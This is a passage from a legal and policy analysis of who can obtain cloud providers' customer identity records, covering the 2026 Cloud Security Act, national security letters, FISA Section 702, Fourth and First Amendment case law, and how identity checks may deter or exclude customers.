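On 26 June 2026, Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, announced the Cloud Security Act and described it in incompatible ways. The Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026) says that cloud providers could "voluntarily report" to the Commerce Department suspected misuse by customers associated with US adversaries. But in the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026), Moolenaar says that the bill "will require" companies to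 protect their products by verifying users' identities.

The official record supports Gottheimer's description. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Cloud Security Act* (2026), H.R. 9546, dates from 30 June, and its full title refers to "exceptions for notifications" to the government about certain foreign entities. The bill concerns the Stored Communications Act's definitions and the parts that list when a provider "may" disclose contents and records. An exception to a ban permits a company to report but does not require it to.

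Moolenaar's words fit the January draft much better. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* also describes a bill that would require know-your-customer rules, and its wording nearly matches that draft's title. The sponsors may have circulated the old text with the new announcement. The House referred H.R. 9546 to its Judiciary Committee, and the bill is still pending.

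An amendment that Gottheimer proposed in June shows how the exceptions could work. It would change the same parts of the Act and let a provider disclose both records and contents if it believed in good faith that the exception applied. The provider could disclose only what was reasonably necessary.

| | Existing emergency exception | January 2026 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the provider report? | No | Yes | No |
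| Data | Records and contents | A "verification" of identity | Records and contents, as far as reasonably necessary |
| Judge's approval first? | No | No | No |
| Reports to Congress | Yearly, on disclosures to the Justice Department | Yearly for five years | None added |

The sponsors have a reasonable case for some exception. Suppose a provider notices that four new companies share a phone number, have each rented 2,000 advanced chips, and pay from the same bank account in Shenzhen. Investigators won't subpoena the records because they don't know about the companies. The provider can close the accounts, but it may be breaking the law if it tells the Commerce Department why. Gottheimer's office says companies are now "generally prohibited" from disclosing customer content or records to the government. As a sponsor, Gottheimer has an obvious interest in describing current law as inadequate,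 but this is also the main premise of Salgado and Litt's argument.

The amendment goes further than this example requires, however, because it covers contents. Section 7.308 did not cover a customer's code, training data or model weights. Under the June amendment, a provider could in some cases give all of these to the government without a warrant. The "reasonably necessary" limit should prevent that where a few invoices would be enough, but the provider would make that judgment itself, under some pressure to disclose more than necessary. A cloud company that needs export licenses from BIS may find it hard to refuse a request for voluntary help.

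Customers would have few ways to object. The Act does not require a provider to tell customers about a voluntary disclosure, and it does not generally restrict what an agency later does with the records. A customer can sue over an unlawful disclosure, but a disclosure within an exception is lawful. If a provider mistook a Singaporean startup for a Chinese one and reported it, the startup would have to find out about the report and then show that the provider had no good-faith belief or had sent more than it needed to.

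Congress receives a count of the accounts whose contents or records providers have voluntarily given the Justice Department in emergencies. For contents, it also receives a summary of the reasons for disclosure in cases that closed without charges. The final part of section 2702, the U.S. Code's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records*, requires this reporting. The June amendment would not add a count for its new exceptions, and the existing count would not include reports to the Commerce Department.

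H.R. 9546 also refers to "specified foreign entities" and cites the tax code, so it probably uses the same broad definition as the January draft. If so, it could allow reports on individuals because of their citizenship, which the November chip rule does not allow. Congress could narrow the bill by limiting it to companies that rent large amounts of computing power. It could also let providers send only a short notice with the customer's name and the reason for suspicion, so that officials would need a subpoena for the account records and a warrant for the contents.

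Neither CDT nor the Global Network Initiative is known to have commented publicly on the 2026 proposals. An exception passed by Congress would remove most of the legal objection they raised in 2024, but it would not address CDT's wider concern that officials should have a reason to investigate someone before obtaining their records.

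## Who else can obtain the records, and what the Constitution protects

Many others besides the Commerce Department can obtain a cloud company's identity records. Suppose an American provider still holds the Lisbon researcher's file a year after the week of training. Police, intelligence agencies, a private company with a lawsuit or a foreign government could each demand it. They would have to meet quite different legal requirements to get it, and the researcher might never find out.

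### Police, lawsuits and data brokers

Police usually start with a subpoena for basic account details, and some regulators can issue one too. The records need only be relevant to an investigation, and a judge normally sees the subpoena only if somebody contests it. The government does not have to tell the customer. The provider may, and many large providers promise to, unless a court orders them not to.

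In a federal lawsuit, a lawyer for either side can sign a subpoena without asking the judge. The Stored Communications Act stops private litigants from getting a customer's files this way, but it doesn't stop them from getting account records. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a copyright holder can, without suing, ask a court clerk for a subpoena that makes a host identify a customer accused of posting a copied work. Under the 2024 proposal, the records a host could be made to hand over would have included a foreign customer's verified name and street address.

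Law enforcement and intelligence agencies also pay brokers for sensitive data instead of going to court, according to *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026). The Stored Communications Act would not stop a struggling host from selling its account records to a broker, though the host's contracts or another privacy law might.

### National security letters

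The FBI can demand some records without a grand jury or a judge by using a national security letter, an administrative subpoena that a senior FBI official signs in a counterterrorism or counterintelligence case. The information must be relevant to a pending national security investigation, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). If the FBI certifies that disclosure could do harm, for instance by alerting a suspect, it can also forbid the company to tell the customer about the letter.

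With a national security letter, the FBI can obtain a customer's name, address and length of service, but not their files. The statute covers providers of communication services, so a company that only rents out chips could arguably refuse. Most large cloud companies also carry email or messages, so they would find that hard to argue. The FBI can also send a separate letter to the customer's bank.

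ODNI counted between 8,865 and 11,158 national security letters a year from 2023 to 2025, containing between 29,203 and 37,267 requests. The requests concerned fewer people, because the FBI often sends several about one person. The figures do not show how many letters went to cloud companies. *An Empirical Analysis on the Use and Reporting of National Security Letters* (2024), by researchers at the University of California San Diego, found inconsistencies within and between the official sources, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the FBI has changed how it uses the letters.

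A company that receives a national security letter with a gag, which bars it from disclosing the letter, can make the government defend the gag in court. Automattic, which runs WordPress.com, says on its *National Security* page that its policy is to request this review for every letter that includes a gag. Smaller hosts may not have a lawyer who knows about this option.

### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) probably matters most to foreign customers, because intelligence agencies may use it only to target non-U.S. persons outside the United States. Each year, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit a certification to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a panel of federal judges that meets in secret. The certification describes the kinds of intelligence they want and the procedures they will follow. The court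 approves the program but not the individual targets.

An analyst can target a person only if the analyst reasonably believes that the person is a foreigner abroad and expects them to have, receive or communicate foreign intelligence. The government can then make a provider hand over data linked to a "selector", such as the person's email address or phone number. ODNI estimates that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, about 20 percent more than in 2024.

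The approved certifications cover foreign governments, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and, since 2025, drugs. According to Defense One (2026), one may also cover foreign hackers who attack critical infrastructure, though hackers who work for a government would already fit the existing list. The legal definition of foreign intelligence includes information about a foreign power or territory that relates to US national defense or foreign affairs. An analyst might plausibly put a state-backed AI laboratory's largest training run in that category, but someone training a small translation model in Lisbon is an unlikely target.

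An identity file would help the analyst a little, because it connects a legal name to the email addresses and phone numbers that serve as selectors. The government may also be able to obtain the file itself. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) notes that Apple says a FISA order can require subscriber information and connection records as well as stored files.

Targets do not normally learn about this surveillance. The government must notify defendants before using the data against them in court. It gave notice under FISA in 12 criminal proceedings between 2023 and 2025, but none involved Section 702.

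In April 2024, Congress widened the list of companies that must help with surveillance under Section 702. The law already covered remote computing services, which include ordinary cloud companies. The new wording adds "any other service provider who has access to equipment" that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as hotels, homes and restaurants. A landlord that houses other companies' servers could now receive an order to help, even if it has no contract with the people who use them.

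Section 702 of FISA lapsed on 12 June 2026, but surveillance under it continues. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders remain valid until they expire, and that the FISA court can still hold a provider in contempt for ignoring one. The court reportedly approved the current certification in March. Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) gives 17 March 2027 as the last day of collection.

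After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. This would protect most foreign customers much better than they are protected now, but it may not happen. Baratta (2026) reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that supporters of Section 702 want to revive it through the annual defense bill. Two senior Republican senators have also asked the administration to prepare an executive order in case one is needed to fill the gap.

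The main dispute in Congress is whether officials should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications. A federal appeals court gave the argument for a warrant some support in 2019, and a district judge did so in December 2024, but the surveillance court has rejected it, according to Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April*. Even if Congress adopts the requirement, it would protect only Americans, so officials could still search for the Lisbon researcher's communications without a warrant.

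### Foreign governments

Foreign police traditionally send a treaty request to the US Justice Department, which takes it to an American judge. The CLOUD Act of 2018 created a faster route for countries that have an agreement with the United States, such as Britain and Australia. In serious criminal cases, their police can send an order directly to an American provider. The order follows their own country's law, and a judge or another independent authority in that country must be able to review it, but no American judge sees it. Foreign police may not use this route to target Americans or people in the United States.

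A government can also seek records from a company on its own territory. If the researcher had rented the GPUs through a reseller in Jakarta, Indonesian police could demand the reseller's file under Indonesian law, and American limits on disclosure would give the researcher little protection.

| Who asks | What they must show | Does a judge approve first? | Who tells the customer? |
|---|---|---|---|
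| Police or regulator with a subpoena | Relevance to an investigation | Usually not | The provider, if it wants to and no court forbids it |
| FBI with a national security letter | Relevance to a national security investigation | No | Nobody, while a gag lasts |
| Intelligence agency under Section 702 | A foreigner abroad who is likely to have foreign intelligence | Only the yearly program | Nobody, unless the government uses the data in court |
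| Private litigant | Relevance to the lawsuit | Usually not | The provider, if it wants to |
| Foreign police under a CLOUD Act agreement | Whatever their own law requires, in a serious case | Not an American judge | Depends on that country's law |

### The third-party doctrine

Congress wrote most of these limits and can remove them. The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, is harder to change, but it probably does not protect the name, address and card number in an identity file.

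In *United States v. Miller* (1976), federal agents investigating an unlicensed whiskey still in Georgia obtained a suspect's checks and deposit slips from two banks, using subpoenas that no judge had issued. The suspect argued that the subpoenas were defective. The Court held that he had no Fourth Amendment interest in the papers, because they were the banks' business records and he had voluntarily given the banks the information. Federal law required the banks to keep such records, but the Court decided that this did not change the result. It would therefore be hard for a cloud customer to argue that a government order to create an identity file entitles the file to Fourth Amendment protection.

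Three years later, in *Smith v. Maryland*, the Court applied the same reasoning to telephones. Without a warrant, police had asked a phone company to record the numbers dialed by a man they suspected of robbing a woman and then making threatening calls to her. The Court held that they did not need one because callers know the phone company receives the numbers they dial. Together the cases established the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they hand to a company.

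Critics have long objected to the third-party doctrine. *Chatrie and the Long and Winding Road to Privacy*, an essay in Law & Liberty, argues that the doctrine disregards the customer's contract with the company, which the common law would have treated as protecting the customer's privacy. The objection is relevant to cloud compute because many cloud contracts promise confidentiality.

The Court first set a serious limit in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The FBI had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone location records with a court order that required less than probable cause. The Court held that the government generally needs a warrant for seven days or more of such records. It reasoned that location records reveal far more about a person's life than deposit slips do, and that people who carry a phone have not really chosen to share them.

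The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*, ruling 6–3 on 29 June 2026 that police had carried out a search when they obtained location data from Google, even though they had taken only about two hours of data. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, police obtained a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to find every phone that had been within 150 meters around the time of the robbery. Google first supplied location data without names for 19 devices. The police narrowed the list in stages, and Google then identified three users, including Okello Chatrie.

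The justices left it to a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid, so Chatrie may still lose. They also left *Miller* and *Smith* in place, as the law firm WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) points out. But they took into account that Google's users treated their location history as a personal journal, and they compared it to emails, documents and photographs that people regard as their own even when a company stores them. By that reasoning, a cloud customer's code, training data and model weights would probably be protected too.

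### Compute logs as bank slips or location trails

No court appears to have decided whether the Fourth Amendment protects months of records about how a customer used rented chips. These logs reveal more than an invoice but less than the customer's files. They might show when each job started, how many chips it used, how much power those chips drew and how much data moved between them.

The government would argue that usage logs are like bank slips. Providers measure usage to bill customers and keep their machines running, and customers expect them to. The logs describe equipment that the provider owns and do not track a person's visits to places like a doctor's office. Justice Alito wrote in his *Chatrie* dissent that a person's Amazon purchase history falls squarely within the third-party doctrine, and a monthly invoice for GPUs is very much like a purchase history. The customer in a large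 training run is also usually a company, which has a weaker claim to the "privacies of life" that the Court wants to protect.

The customer could reply that the logs give a continuous record of past work that they never meant to show anyone. The logs would reveal when a laboratory started a secret project, how large it was and perhaps that it failed. A 2018 federal appeals court decision gives this argument some support. The court held that a city-owned utility in Naperville, Illinois, carried out a search when it recorded homes' electricity use every 15 minutes, because the readings could reveal what people did indoors. But the court found the search reasonable, and the case concerned homes rather than data centers.

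Laperruque and Ringrose draw two questions from the *Chatrie* opinion: whether the data is highly sensitive, and whether the customer shared it because they wanted the company to see or use it. The Court did not set out the test quite so neatly, and Laperruque works at the Center for Democracy & Technology, which opposed the 2024 cloud rule. Still, the questions help distinguish the records. A passport scan is sensitive, but it fails the second question because the customer sends it for the provider to look at. An invoice fails for the same reason. Detailed readings of what happened inside a job have a better claim to protection, because the customer wanted computing power and the readings were a by-product.

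Daniel Solove, a law professor who founded the training company TeachPrivacy (2026), thinks the Court is shrinking the third-party doctrine until it rarely applies. He also notes a weakness in the Court's reasoning, since bank accounts and telephones were already indispensable in the 1970s. If courts take that point seriously, they may eventually protect ordinary account records, but they would have to overrule *Miller* to do so.

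The login history is probably the hardest part of the identity file to classify. After *Carpenter*, several appeals courts held that police need no warrant to learn which subscriber used an internet address. A long series of addresses is different, because it shows where somebody has been. Carpenter's phone recorded his location about 101 times a day, while the researcher in Lisbon logs in six times:

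101 × 127 days ≈ 12,800 location points

6 × 365 × 6 years ≈ 13,100 logins

After six years, the provider would therefore have about as many entries on a regular customer as the FBI had on Carpenter. The entries would be much less precise, since an IP address often reveals only a city, and most would come from the same desk. But the Court held in *Chatrie* that once data is protected, it does not matter how much of it the government takes. Of the records in the file, an individual's login history seems closest to a location trail, while a company's invoices and chip counts look more like bank slips.

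### Whether the provider can insist on a judge

A cloud company has its own Fourth Amendment rights in its records, even when its customers have none in them. Los Angeles used to require hotels to record their guests' names, addresses and cars, keep the register for 90 days and show it to any police officer who asked. A hotelkeeper who refused could be jailed for up to six months. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule 5–4 because hotels had no chance to get a neutral decision-maker to review a demand before they faced punishment. The city could still require hotels to keep the register.

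The ruling suggests that the government could order cloud companies to keep identity records, but would usually have to let them contest a demand for those records before handing them over. This protection is modest because an official could use an administrative subpoena without showing probable cause, and the company would have to take the step of objecting. The right to object also belongs to the company, so a provider that wants to stay on good terms with the Commerce Department can hand over the records without a challenge.

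*Patel* may be more of a problem for section 7.308, which would have required regular reports without any individual demand. In January 2019, a federal judge in New York relied on *Patel* to block a city law that would have made Airbnb and a competitor submit data about their hosts every month. The federal government could answer that the city wanted information about practically every host, while section 7.308 concerned a small number of very large foreign training runs. The federal government would also have a stronger interest in preventing cyberattacks than the city had in policing short-term rentals.

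### Customers outside the United States

The Fourth Amendment protects "the people", a term that excludes most foreigners abroad. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), American agents working with Mexican police searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico without a warrant. The Supreme Court held that the Amendment did not apply because the man had no substantial voluntary connection with the United States.

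That search took place abroad, but the Constitution probably would not protect the Lisbon researcher even if the file is on a server in Virginia. In a 2016 case about Section 702, a federal appeals court held that the government needed no warrant to collect a foreigner's emails inside the United States, because the foreigner was overseas. An American in Lisbon could still invoke the Constitution. The 2024 proposal would therefore have collected verified records mainly about people who cannot invoke it.

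The researcher has the right under the EU's GDPR to ask the provider what data it holds about them and who has received it, and to complain to the Portuguese data protection authority if the answer is unsatisfactory. An American gag order may keep the provider from answering fully.

In 2015 and 2020, the EU's highest court struck down two arrangements for sending personal data to the United States, partly because American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. Their replacement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework of 2023, relies on Executive Order 14086, which President Biden signed in October 2022. The order requires surveillance to be necessary and proportionate, and creates a complaints procedure for people in qualifying countries.

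The researcher would complain through the Portuguese authority, without having to prove that anyone had spied on them. A civil liberties officer at ODNI would investigate, and the researcher could then appeal to the Data Protection Review Court, whose judges come from outside the government. The court can order agencies to delete data, but the researcher would receive only a standard reply and would not learn from it whether they had been under surveillance.

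It is hard to know how well this works. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported in September 2025 that the agencies had updated their policies to comply with the order. Its report is evidence of their written rules more than their conduct, and the board had lacked a quorum since January, when President Trump dismissed three of its members. The EU's General Court also upheld the framework in September, and the French politician who had challenged it appealed.

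The complaints procedure also covers only signals intelligence, so it would probably not help someone whose cloud provider had sent a report to the Commerce Department or answered an ordinary subpoena. A customer in São Paulo could not use the procedure at all, because Brazil is not a qualifying country. A president could revoke the order without asking Congress.

### Using the data for something else

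Officials can end up using data for purposes other than the one that justified collecting it, as they did under Section 702. Congress authorized that surveillance for gathering foreign intelligence, but the targets also talk to Americans, whose messages end up in the same databases. For years the FBI could search those databases without a warrant, even when it was looking only for evidence of ordinary crimes. Someone who had emailed a foreign target could therefore come up in an investigation unrelated to national security.

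Congress largely ended searches for that purpose in 2024, except in emergencies or to meet the government's duty to give evidence to defendants. The FBI's searches for Americans' data for any reason fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. ODNI attributes the low recent numbers largely to technical controls, stricter policies and more cautious staff. Limits on use can evidently reduce searches, although these came 16 years after the program began.

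The same 2024 law also let officials search the data to vet foreigners who want to travel to the United States, and it added international drug trafficking to the definition of foreign intelligence.

Officials could similarly use cloud identity records for new purposes. A file that a provider created to help trace hackers would also interest a visa officer, a tax inspector or an official looking for breaches of export controls. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts how federal agencies share personal records, but it generally protects only American citizens and permanent residents. Most of the people named in section 7.308 reports would have been neither.

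## Anonymity, free expression and people shut out

An identity check can keep people off American servers even if no official asks for their records. Some customers would rather go without a server than give the host a verified name, and others have no document the host accepts.

### Why people rent servers anonymously

Most people who run a website under a pseudonym hide their identity from readers but pay their host by card, so the host can usually trace them. A smaller group also hides from the host, for example by paying in cryptocurrency. The 2024 proposed rule would have ended the smaller group's anonymity and tied the card payers' accounts more firmly to their legal names, at least for foreigners on American servers.

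Many of the uses are mundane. The Consumer Choice Center mentions people who rent servers to store their documents and photos, run AI models or help operate a cryptocurrency network. Security researchers rent servers under unfamiliar names because attackers avoid addresses that belong to security companies. Some AI developers publish only under a pseudonym. In June 2023 a developer known as kaiokendev posted a method that let a language model read texts four times as long as before. Meta researchers had independently found much the same method and acknowledged the post in their paper.

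Anonymity matters more to people in countries that censor the internet. They can reach blocked websites through a server abroad that fetches the pages for them. Volunteers rent cheap servers as relays for Tor, a network that hides which sites its users visit, and others set up a private VPN server for relatives. The US government has encouraged this. In September 2022, during mass protests in Iran, the Treasury Department widened a sanctions exemption to let American companies offer ordinary Iranians more cloud services, which VPNs and similar tools often depend on. Under the 2024 proposal, an Iranian signing up for these services would first have had to give the American company a legal name and a street address.

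Account records can endanger users even without identity checks, as a case involving an email account rather than a server shows. In 2004 the Chinese journalist Shi Tao used a Yahoo account to send a website abroad the government's instructions for covering the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square crackdown. Yahoo's Chinese business gave the authorities account records that helped to identify him, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison. Yahoo had not checked a passport, but the login records led to the newspaper where Shi worked. A verified name would have let the police identify him without that step.

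Yahoo later helped found the Global Network Initiative, which warned BIS that the 2024 proposal could harm civil-society organizations and marginalized people around the world. In a separate article, *Data localization*, the group argues that more data sharing between countries could help authoritarian governments track people in exile. For cloud records, that danger is probably greatest at foreign resellers, because local police can approach them directly.

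The Center for Democracy & Technology also worried about Americans who would hand over documents to prove their status. It singled out journalists, dissidents and business people who often travel abroad, but gave no example of a cloud company's records harming one of them. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition expected the worst harm to fall on people under repressive governments, who rely on VPNs, forums and file storage. Providers might have to refuse these people if they couldn't verify them.

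The coalition's members sell such services, so they have a commercial reason to object. The coalition also disputes that VPNs belong under the rule. BIS listed "proxy services" without saying whether that included VPNs. If BIS had excluded VPNs, ordinary VPN users would have avoided the identity check, but a foreign volunteer who rented an American server to run a VPN for others would still have faced it.

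### Free-speech arguments

The First Amendment limits what the government can do to speakers, including when it orders a private company to collect their names. It offers much stronger protection to someone who publishes a website from a rented server than to someone who only rents a processor.

Americans have a right to publish anonymously. The Supreme Court upheld that right in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). Margaret McIntyre had handed out leaflets against a school tax, some of them unsigned. Ohio required a name on campaign literature and fined her $100, according to a summary by the FEC, the federal election regulator. The Court struck down the law and called anonymity "a shield from the tyranny of the majority". It objected in particular that the law was so broad that it covered truthful leaflets by people acting alone, even months before a vote.

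In *Watchtower v. Stratton* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio village's rule that people register with the mayor's office before going door to door to promote a cause, partly because registering took away canvassers' anonymity. Someone who must identify themselves before putting up a political website is in a similar position, even if, as the government could reply, the site's readers would never see the name in the host's file.

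But the village's rule applied to canvassing, while a cloud rule covers payroll software and weather forecasts as well as political websites. Courts are generally more tolerant of a rule that applies to every buyer of a product, even if some of the buyers are speakers. In 1983, the Supreme Court struck down Minnesota's special tax on ink and paper because it singled out the press, but the Court did not object to newspapers paying ordinary sales tax. A check on all cloud customers looks more like the sales tax. A customer who uses rented chips to process private data would have almost no anonymous-speech claim.

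A second argument is that computer code is speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government required an export license. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one for Bernstein. It held that encryption source code is expression when cryptographers use it to communicate, and that the export rules restrained this speech in advance. It also found that the rules gave officials unlimited discretion and had too few procedural safeguards.

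People often cite the panel's opinion in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) without mentioning that the Ninth Circuit withdrew it that September so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. One judge in the panel's majority had also seen merit in the dissent, according to Internet Library, a collection of internet law decisions. The government relaxed its encryption rules in 2000, and the larger group never decided whether the First Amendment protects source code. Another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held that year that it does.

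A developer would have a good claim under these cases for publishing training code, but a poor one for running it on eight rented GPUs, because running a program doesn't communicate anything. Model weights are harder to classify. Developers publish them, but nobody can read billions of numbers the way a programmer reads code, and no court is known to have decided whether weights are speech.

The third argument concerns freedom of association. California used to require charities to give the state attorney general a list of their major donors. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down this requirement 6–3. It found that the state collected sensitive information from tens of thousands of charities but hardly ever used it to start an investigation. California had promised to keep the lists confidential but had mistakenly posted nearly 2,000 of them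 on its public website.

*Bonta* is probably the best case for objecting to a check on the rental itself, because the objection doesn't depend on the customer publishing anything. If an activist group rents a server, the identity file may show who controls the group and who logs in. But California collected every donor list directly, whereas the 2024 proposal would have routinely sent identity files to the government only for large training runs. Investors in an AI company also have a weaker claim to privacy than a charity's donors.

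The government's most useful recent case is *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to uphold a Texas law that makes websites with a lot of sexually explicit material verify users' ages. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) explains that the Court recognized a burden on adults but applied a less demanding test than it had used for a similar federal law in 2004. The government could argue that showing a passport to rent a server is also only an incidental burden on speech. EFF, a digital-rights group, criticized the ruling because people who identify themselves online can't be sure whether a website will keep or share the information.

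*Paxton* doesn't easily extend to cloud servers. FIRE's *Supreme Court case upholding age-verification for online adult content* stresses the Court's premise that nobody has a right to see material obscene to minors without proving their age. No comparable principle says that people must prove their nationality to run a political website. The Texas law also forbids companies to keep the identifying information, while the 2024 proposal would have required them to keep it for at least two years.

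| Case | Does it apply to renting a processor? | Does it apply to publishing with it? |
|---|---|---|
| *McIntyre* (anonymous speech) | Hardly | Yes, though a rule for all customers is easier to defend |
| *Bernstein* (code as speech) | No | Source code, yes; model weights, unclear. The opinion is no longer binding |
| *Bonta* (private association) | Yes, if the records reveal who belongs to or supports a group | Yes, on the same condition |
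| *Paxton* (age verification) | Helps the government only by analogy | Helps the government mainly with material that a state may keep from children |

All the objections face the same problem, because the 2024 proposal was mostly about foreigners abroad. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. An Iranian dissident in Lisbon therefore could not expect to win a First Amendment challenge in an American court.

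American readers might sue instead. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that made Americans return a card to the post office before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad. An American who follows the dissident's website could make a similar argument, but would first have to show that the identity check had kept the site offline. An American who had to send in a passport to prove their own status would have a simpler case, though sending a passport is a smaller burden than a ban.

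### Do people avoid services that identify them?

No known published study has measured how cloud customers respond to identity checks. The closest evidence is about what people read and searched for after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US internet surveillance.

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use*, counted visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism over 32 months. Visits fell by roughly 20 to 30 percent after the Snowden revelations, depending on the analysis. Marthews and Tucker, in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, used Google data on 282 search terms in 11 countries. They had people rate how likely each term was to get someone into trouble with the US government, and found that searches for the riskiest terms fell by about 5 percent. Both studies found an effect, but its size is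 quite uncertain. They compare behavior before and after a single event, so other changes in the news could explain part of the fall.

In a 2013 survey of 520 American writers by PEN America, a free-expression group, 16 percent said they had avoided writing or speaking about a particular topic because of surveillance. These writers are closer to the journalists CDT had in mind, but their answers are self-reported, and those who worry about surveillance may have been more willing to respond.

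Age checks are a better comparison, because people must identify themselves before using a service. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang et al., 2025) compared Google searches in each American state that had introduced age checks with searches in a weighted mix of states that had no such law. Three months after the laws began, searches for Pornhub, the largest website that complied, were down 51 percent. Searches for the largest one that ignored the laws were up 48 percent, and searches for VPNs were up 24 percent. The first figure overstates how many people the checks put off, because Pornhub blocked all visitors in most of these states instead of checking their ages.

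These results apply only loosely to cloud computing. People are probably more embarrassed to show a passport to a pornography site than to a hosting company, and a business with its data on Amazon's servers can't switch as easily as someone looking for a video. But a person who rents a five-dollar server can switch within an hour. The most likely effect is that many small customers would move to a foreign host that doesn't check identity. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition expected this, and also expected some people to give false details or do without the service.

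Researchers could directly test how identity checks affect sign-ups by comparing Indian hosting companies before and after September 2022, when customer validation became compulsory there, with similar companies elsewhere in Asia. No such comparison is publicly known.

### People who cannot pass the check

Some people would be willing to identify themselves but unable to do so. Refugees and stateless people with technical skills, for example, may have a valid travel document that the verification software doesn't recognize. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity, but this figure is a poor guide to how many customers a cloud check would exclude, because many of those people are children and very few of the rest want to rent an American server.

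The 2024 proposal would have let providers use databases instead of documents, which could help some of these people, but its address requirement was stricter than the American rule for banks. In the text in AGORA, a foreign customer without a home or business street address may give only a US military post office box instead. The bank rule, which has similar wording, also accepts the address of a relative or another contact person. BIS left that option out, so a refugee living in a camp could have found it harder to satisfy a web host than an American bank. BIS could fix this by adding it.

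Verification software also rejects people whose documents are perfectly good. Fatima and colleagues (2024) tested five commercial products that compare a selfie with an identity document on 3,991 people. One of the better products wrongly rejected about 10.5 percent of them. Another rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than others. At BIS's highest estimate of 1.8 million checks a year, an error rate like that of the better product would give

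1,800,000 × 0.105 = 189,000 wrongful rejections

Most of these people would presumably pass on a second attempt or with help from support staff. The proposal required providers to plan for redress, but a small host might decide that helping a customer who pays five dollars isn't worth the effort.

Name matching causes a different kind of error. Companies compare their customers with government sanctions lists, and many names on those lists are common or have several spellings in the Latin alphabet. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because the American credit bureau TransUnion had falsely matched him to the Treasury's list by comparing only first and last names. The resulting lawsuit, which the Supreme Court decided in 2021, concerned 8,185 people whom TransUnion had wrongly flagged. Checking dates of birth would have prevented many of these errors, so collecting less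 data can sometimes make a check less fair.

People from restricted countries who live elsewhere can also lose access because of their travels. In December 2018 the messaging company Slack closed the accounts of some people in Canada and Europe after linking them to Iran and other countries under US sanctions. Slack had relied on IP addresses, which can reflect a short visit to relatives. It later apologized. A cloud company with years of login history could make the same mistake. The November 2026 chip rule, which ignores nationality, gives companies less reason to cut off individuals in this way than the January 2026 House draft would have.

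### How Commerce could bar a person or a country

The two "special measures" in Executive Order 13984 would have shut people out by design, and the 2024 proposal described how the Commerce Secretary would use them.

The first measure applied to specific foreign people and companies with a pattern of using American servers for cyberattacks or supplying those servers to attackers. Before barring them or putting conditions on their accounts, the Secretary would have to consider how much of their business was legitimate and whether a milder step would be enough.

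The second measure could apply to everyone in a foreign country or region. The Secretary would need reasonable grounds to find that a "significant number" of foreigners there supplied or obtained American servers for attacks. The proposal didn't define "significant". One factor in the decision was whether the country had a legal assistance treaty with the United States, and how well its officials had cooperated. Customers would therefore be more likely to lose access if their government was unhelpful to American investigators. Because the measure was based on location, it could cut off a journalist who stayed in the country but not a colleague who had fled. The proposal made no exception for journalists or aid organizations, although the Secretary could have imposed conditions that spared them.

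The proposal included some safeguards. The Secretary had to consult the State, Treasury, Defense, Justice and Homeland Security departments and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary also had to consider harm to legitimate business and explain the decision in an unclassified written statement, and two congressional committees had to be notified within ten days. A measure would lapse after 365 days unless the Secretary published an extension, but the proposal didn't limit the number of extensions.

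The explanatory notice and the rule's text give different timelines. In the notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that a decision would take effect 30 days after publication. Under the rule's text, the measure takes effect immediately, but providers don't have to act for 180 days. Five extra months would make a considerable difference to a small organization that has to move its website and archives to another host.

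The proposal set out no way for the people it barred to object. It didn't require the Secretary to notify them individually, show them the evidence, hear their side or consider an appeal. A provider facing a fine under the same rule would have received a written notice and 30 days to argue against it, and the Secretary would then have had 30 days to decide. BIS said it had looked at the Treasury's sanctions procedures when drafting the special measures. Those procedures let people on the sanctions list petition for removal, but BIS did not include an equivalent.

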